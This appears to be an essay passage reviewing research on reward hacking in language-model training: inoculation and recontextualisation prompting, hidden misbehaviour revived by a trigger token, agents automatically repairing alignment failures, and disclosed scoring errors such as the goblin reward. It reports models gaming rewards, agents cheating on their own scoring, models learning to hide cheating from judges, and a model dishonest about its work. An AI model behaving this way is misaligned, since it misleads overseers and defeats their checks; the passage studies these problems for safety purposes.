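A drawback of inoculation is that asking for misbehaviour makes the model produce more of it during training. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by having the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour. The developer then trains the model as if it had written those answers under a prompt that permits the misbehaviour.

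For example, a model might answer a question after an instruction not to flatter the user, so most of its answers will be free of flattery. If a flattering answer still gets through and scores well, training strengthens the link between flattery and a prompt that allows it. The training step omits the instruction not to flatter, so the model is not rewarded for disobeying it. The method is appealing because the developer does not have to fix the faulty scoring, as the title of Azarbal's paper, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*, indicates.

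### Where inoculation falls short

A model trained in this way can still misbehave. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious. The model seemed fine with ordinary prompts but misbehaved when told it was evil. Telling it that it wrote code, even secure code, also brought back some of the misbehaviour.

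Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text that users cannot type, and removing the token after training. In their tests on harmful advice and similar tasks, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after ordinary inoculation, but at most 8% after training with the token. The misbehaviour returned when they put the token back, so it had been hidden rather than erased.

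The method worked much less well on sycophancy, which is closer to the errors that human raters make. Africa and Holmes trained models to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, using the instruction "Behave as if the user's solution is correct." On new problems, Qwen agreed with 30% of wrong answers without inoculation, 18% with ordinary inoculation and 27% with the special token. OLMo agreed with about 15% both with and without ordinary inoculation, and with 18% with the token.

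A developer also has to know roughly which behaviour to permit. If raters believe the Great Wall myth, a prompt asking the model to answer as the rater expects might keep it from repeating the myth to everyone else, but a developer who knew about the myth could correct the scores instead. Inoculation is more useful when the developer knows the kind of error but can't find every instance, as with a large collection of programming tasks whose tests may have loopholes. Wong and colleagues found that a judge's penalties cover only the hacks it catches. A general permission in the prompt also applies to hacks the judge misses.

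Permission probably helps less if the policy already aims to please its raters in general, as Marks's model did. Such a model is already disposed to cheat, so it doesn't have to learn this from the next error. I would therefore use inoculation from the start of reinforcement learning, before reward hacking can shape the model. Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup against the spread of misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview.

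### Repairing known failures afterwards

AI agents can now do much of the work of fixing failures that a developer can name and measure. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that trained models to be less sycophantic and less politically biased. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026, extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

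For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another model had checked the agent's code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

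The evaluator used three to five benchmarks per failure, and calculated for each one

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average is 53%. Requiring progress on every benchmark matters because agents that optimised only one did not find methods that generalised. A developer who finds one scoring error and writes one test for it is likely to end up with a fix that does not generalise either.

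According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by experienced safety researchers. However, the researchers could not revise their proposals, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

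In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

The repairs lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The evaluator rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be chance, which with such small tests meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated on their own scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method to get a luckier result. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

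This approach cannot fix unknown failures, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. The study's rules also excluded rare failures. To leave room for improvement, the researchers used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, so a failure that lowered the score by only a few points would not have qualified. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, too few to reliably catch a lie that a model tells once in 1,000 answers.

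Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a developer repairs a model and then resumes training on feedback from the same raters, any exploitable errors the raters still make will push the model back towards the behaviour it unlearned. A repair is therefore more likely to last if the developer also corrects the raters' scores or makes the repair the last stage of training.

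### Scoring mistakes that developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one scoring error in unusual detail. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used both words even more. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned one of these creatures.

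Responses given under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest did. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became training data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

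Goblins are harmless, but the mechanism would be the same for a reward that slightly favoured misleading answers. The case also shows that a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, so it is risky to rely on a prompt to contain bad behaviour. This wasn't inoculation, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and not for goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress goblins in Codex, its programming tool.

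Developers have also let judges see reasoning they were not supposed to score. OpenAI found that in some of its training, the models that scored answers had access to the private reasoning of the model being trained. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If a judge marks a model down for reasoning openly about cheating, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it, and the developer loses one of its best ways to detect cheating. OpenAI found little sign that these incidents had this effect, though it expects that enough such training would.

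In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview and praises the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't say what in the training made the model more deceptive.

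### Safety cases for training

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, like the one Buhl's team sketched for debate. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

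*OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (2026), a Chinese press report by Bu Shuqing, describes proposed measures, several of which concern scoring. People and automated systems would review the training data, and developers would adjust the graders. Agents would look for and fix training tasks that a model could reward hack. A colleague would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and any of several senior leaders could veto the training run. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

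The proposal also covers how the goblins spread. It calls for developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its influence. *OpenAI Proposes Safety Principles for Frontier AI Training* (2026), from the technology site ITHome, gives generating data and scoring other models as examples of such uses. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that OpenAI now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

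These measures would make it easier to find and correct scoring errors, but the two press accounts mention no limit on how often the scoring may be wrong. OpenAI's published figures on the goblins also don't show how much extra reward a goblin earned, or how often the same scoring accepted a false answer. Developers have disclosed individual mistakes, but there appears to be no public measurement of the rate of exploitable errors in the training of any leading model. Without one, an executive with a veto has to judge whether few mistakes are known because errors are rare or because many haven't been found.

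*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, gives the false positive rates of seven open judges on 14 patterns of cheating in maths answers. It also tests whether these rates can predict which pattern a small model will adopt during reinforcement learning. The rates were not enough by themselves. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the pattern the model adopted was neither the one that fooled the judge most often nor the one the model was most inclined to try.

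This fits the earlier calculation, where the strength of training's effect depends on how often a policy tries a trick as well as on what the trick earns. Suppose that in 10,000 answers, a policy tries one trick once, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. It tries a second trick 20 times, and the judge accepts it 5% of the time. Each succeeds about once. The policy tries a third trick 10 times, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it succeeds about six times and is the most likely to spread. A developer could show how exposed its training is by publishing how often its policy tries each trick it knows about and how often the judge accepts it.
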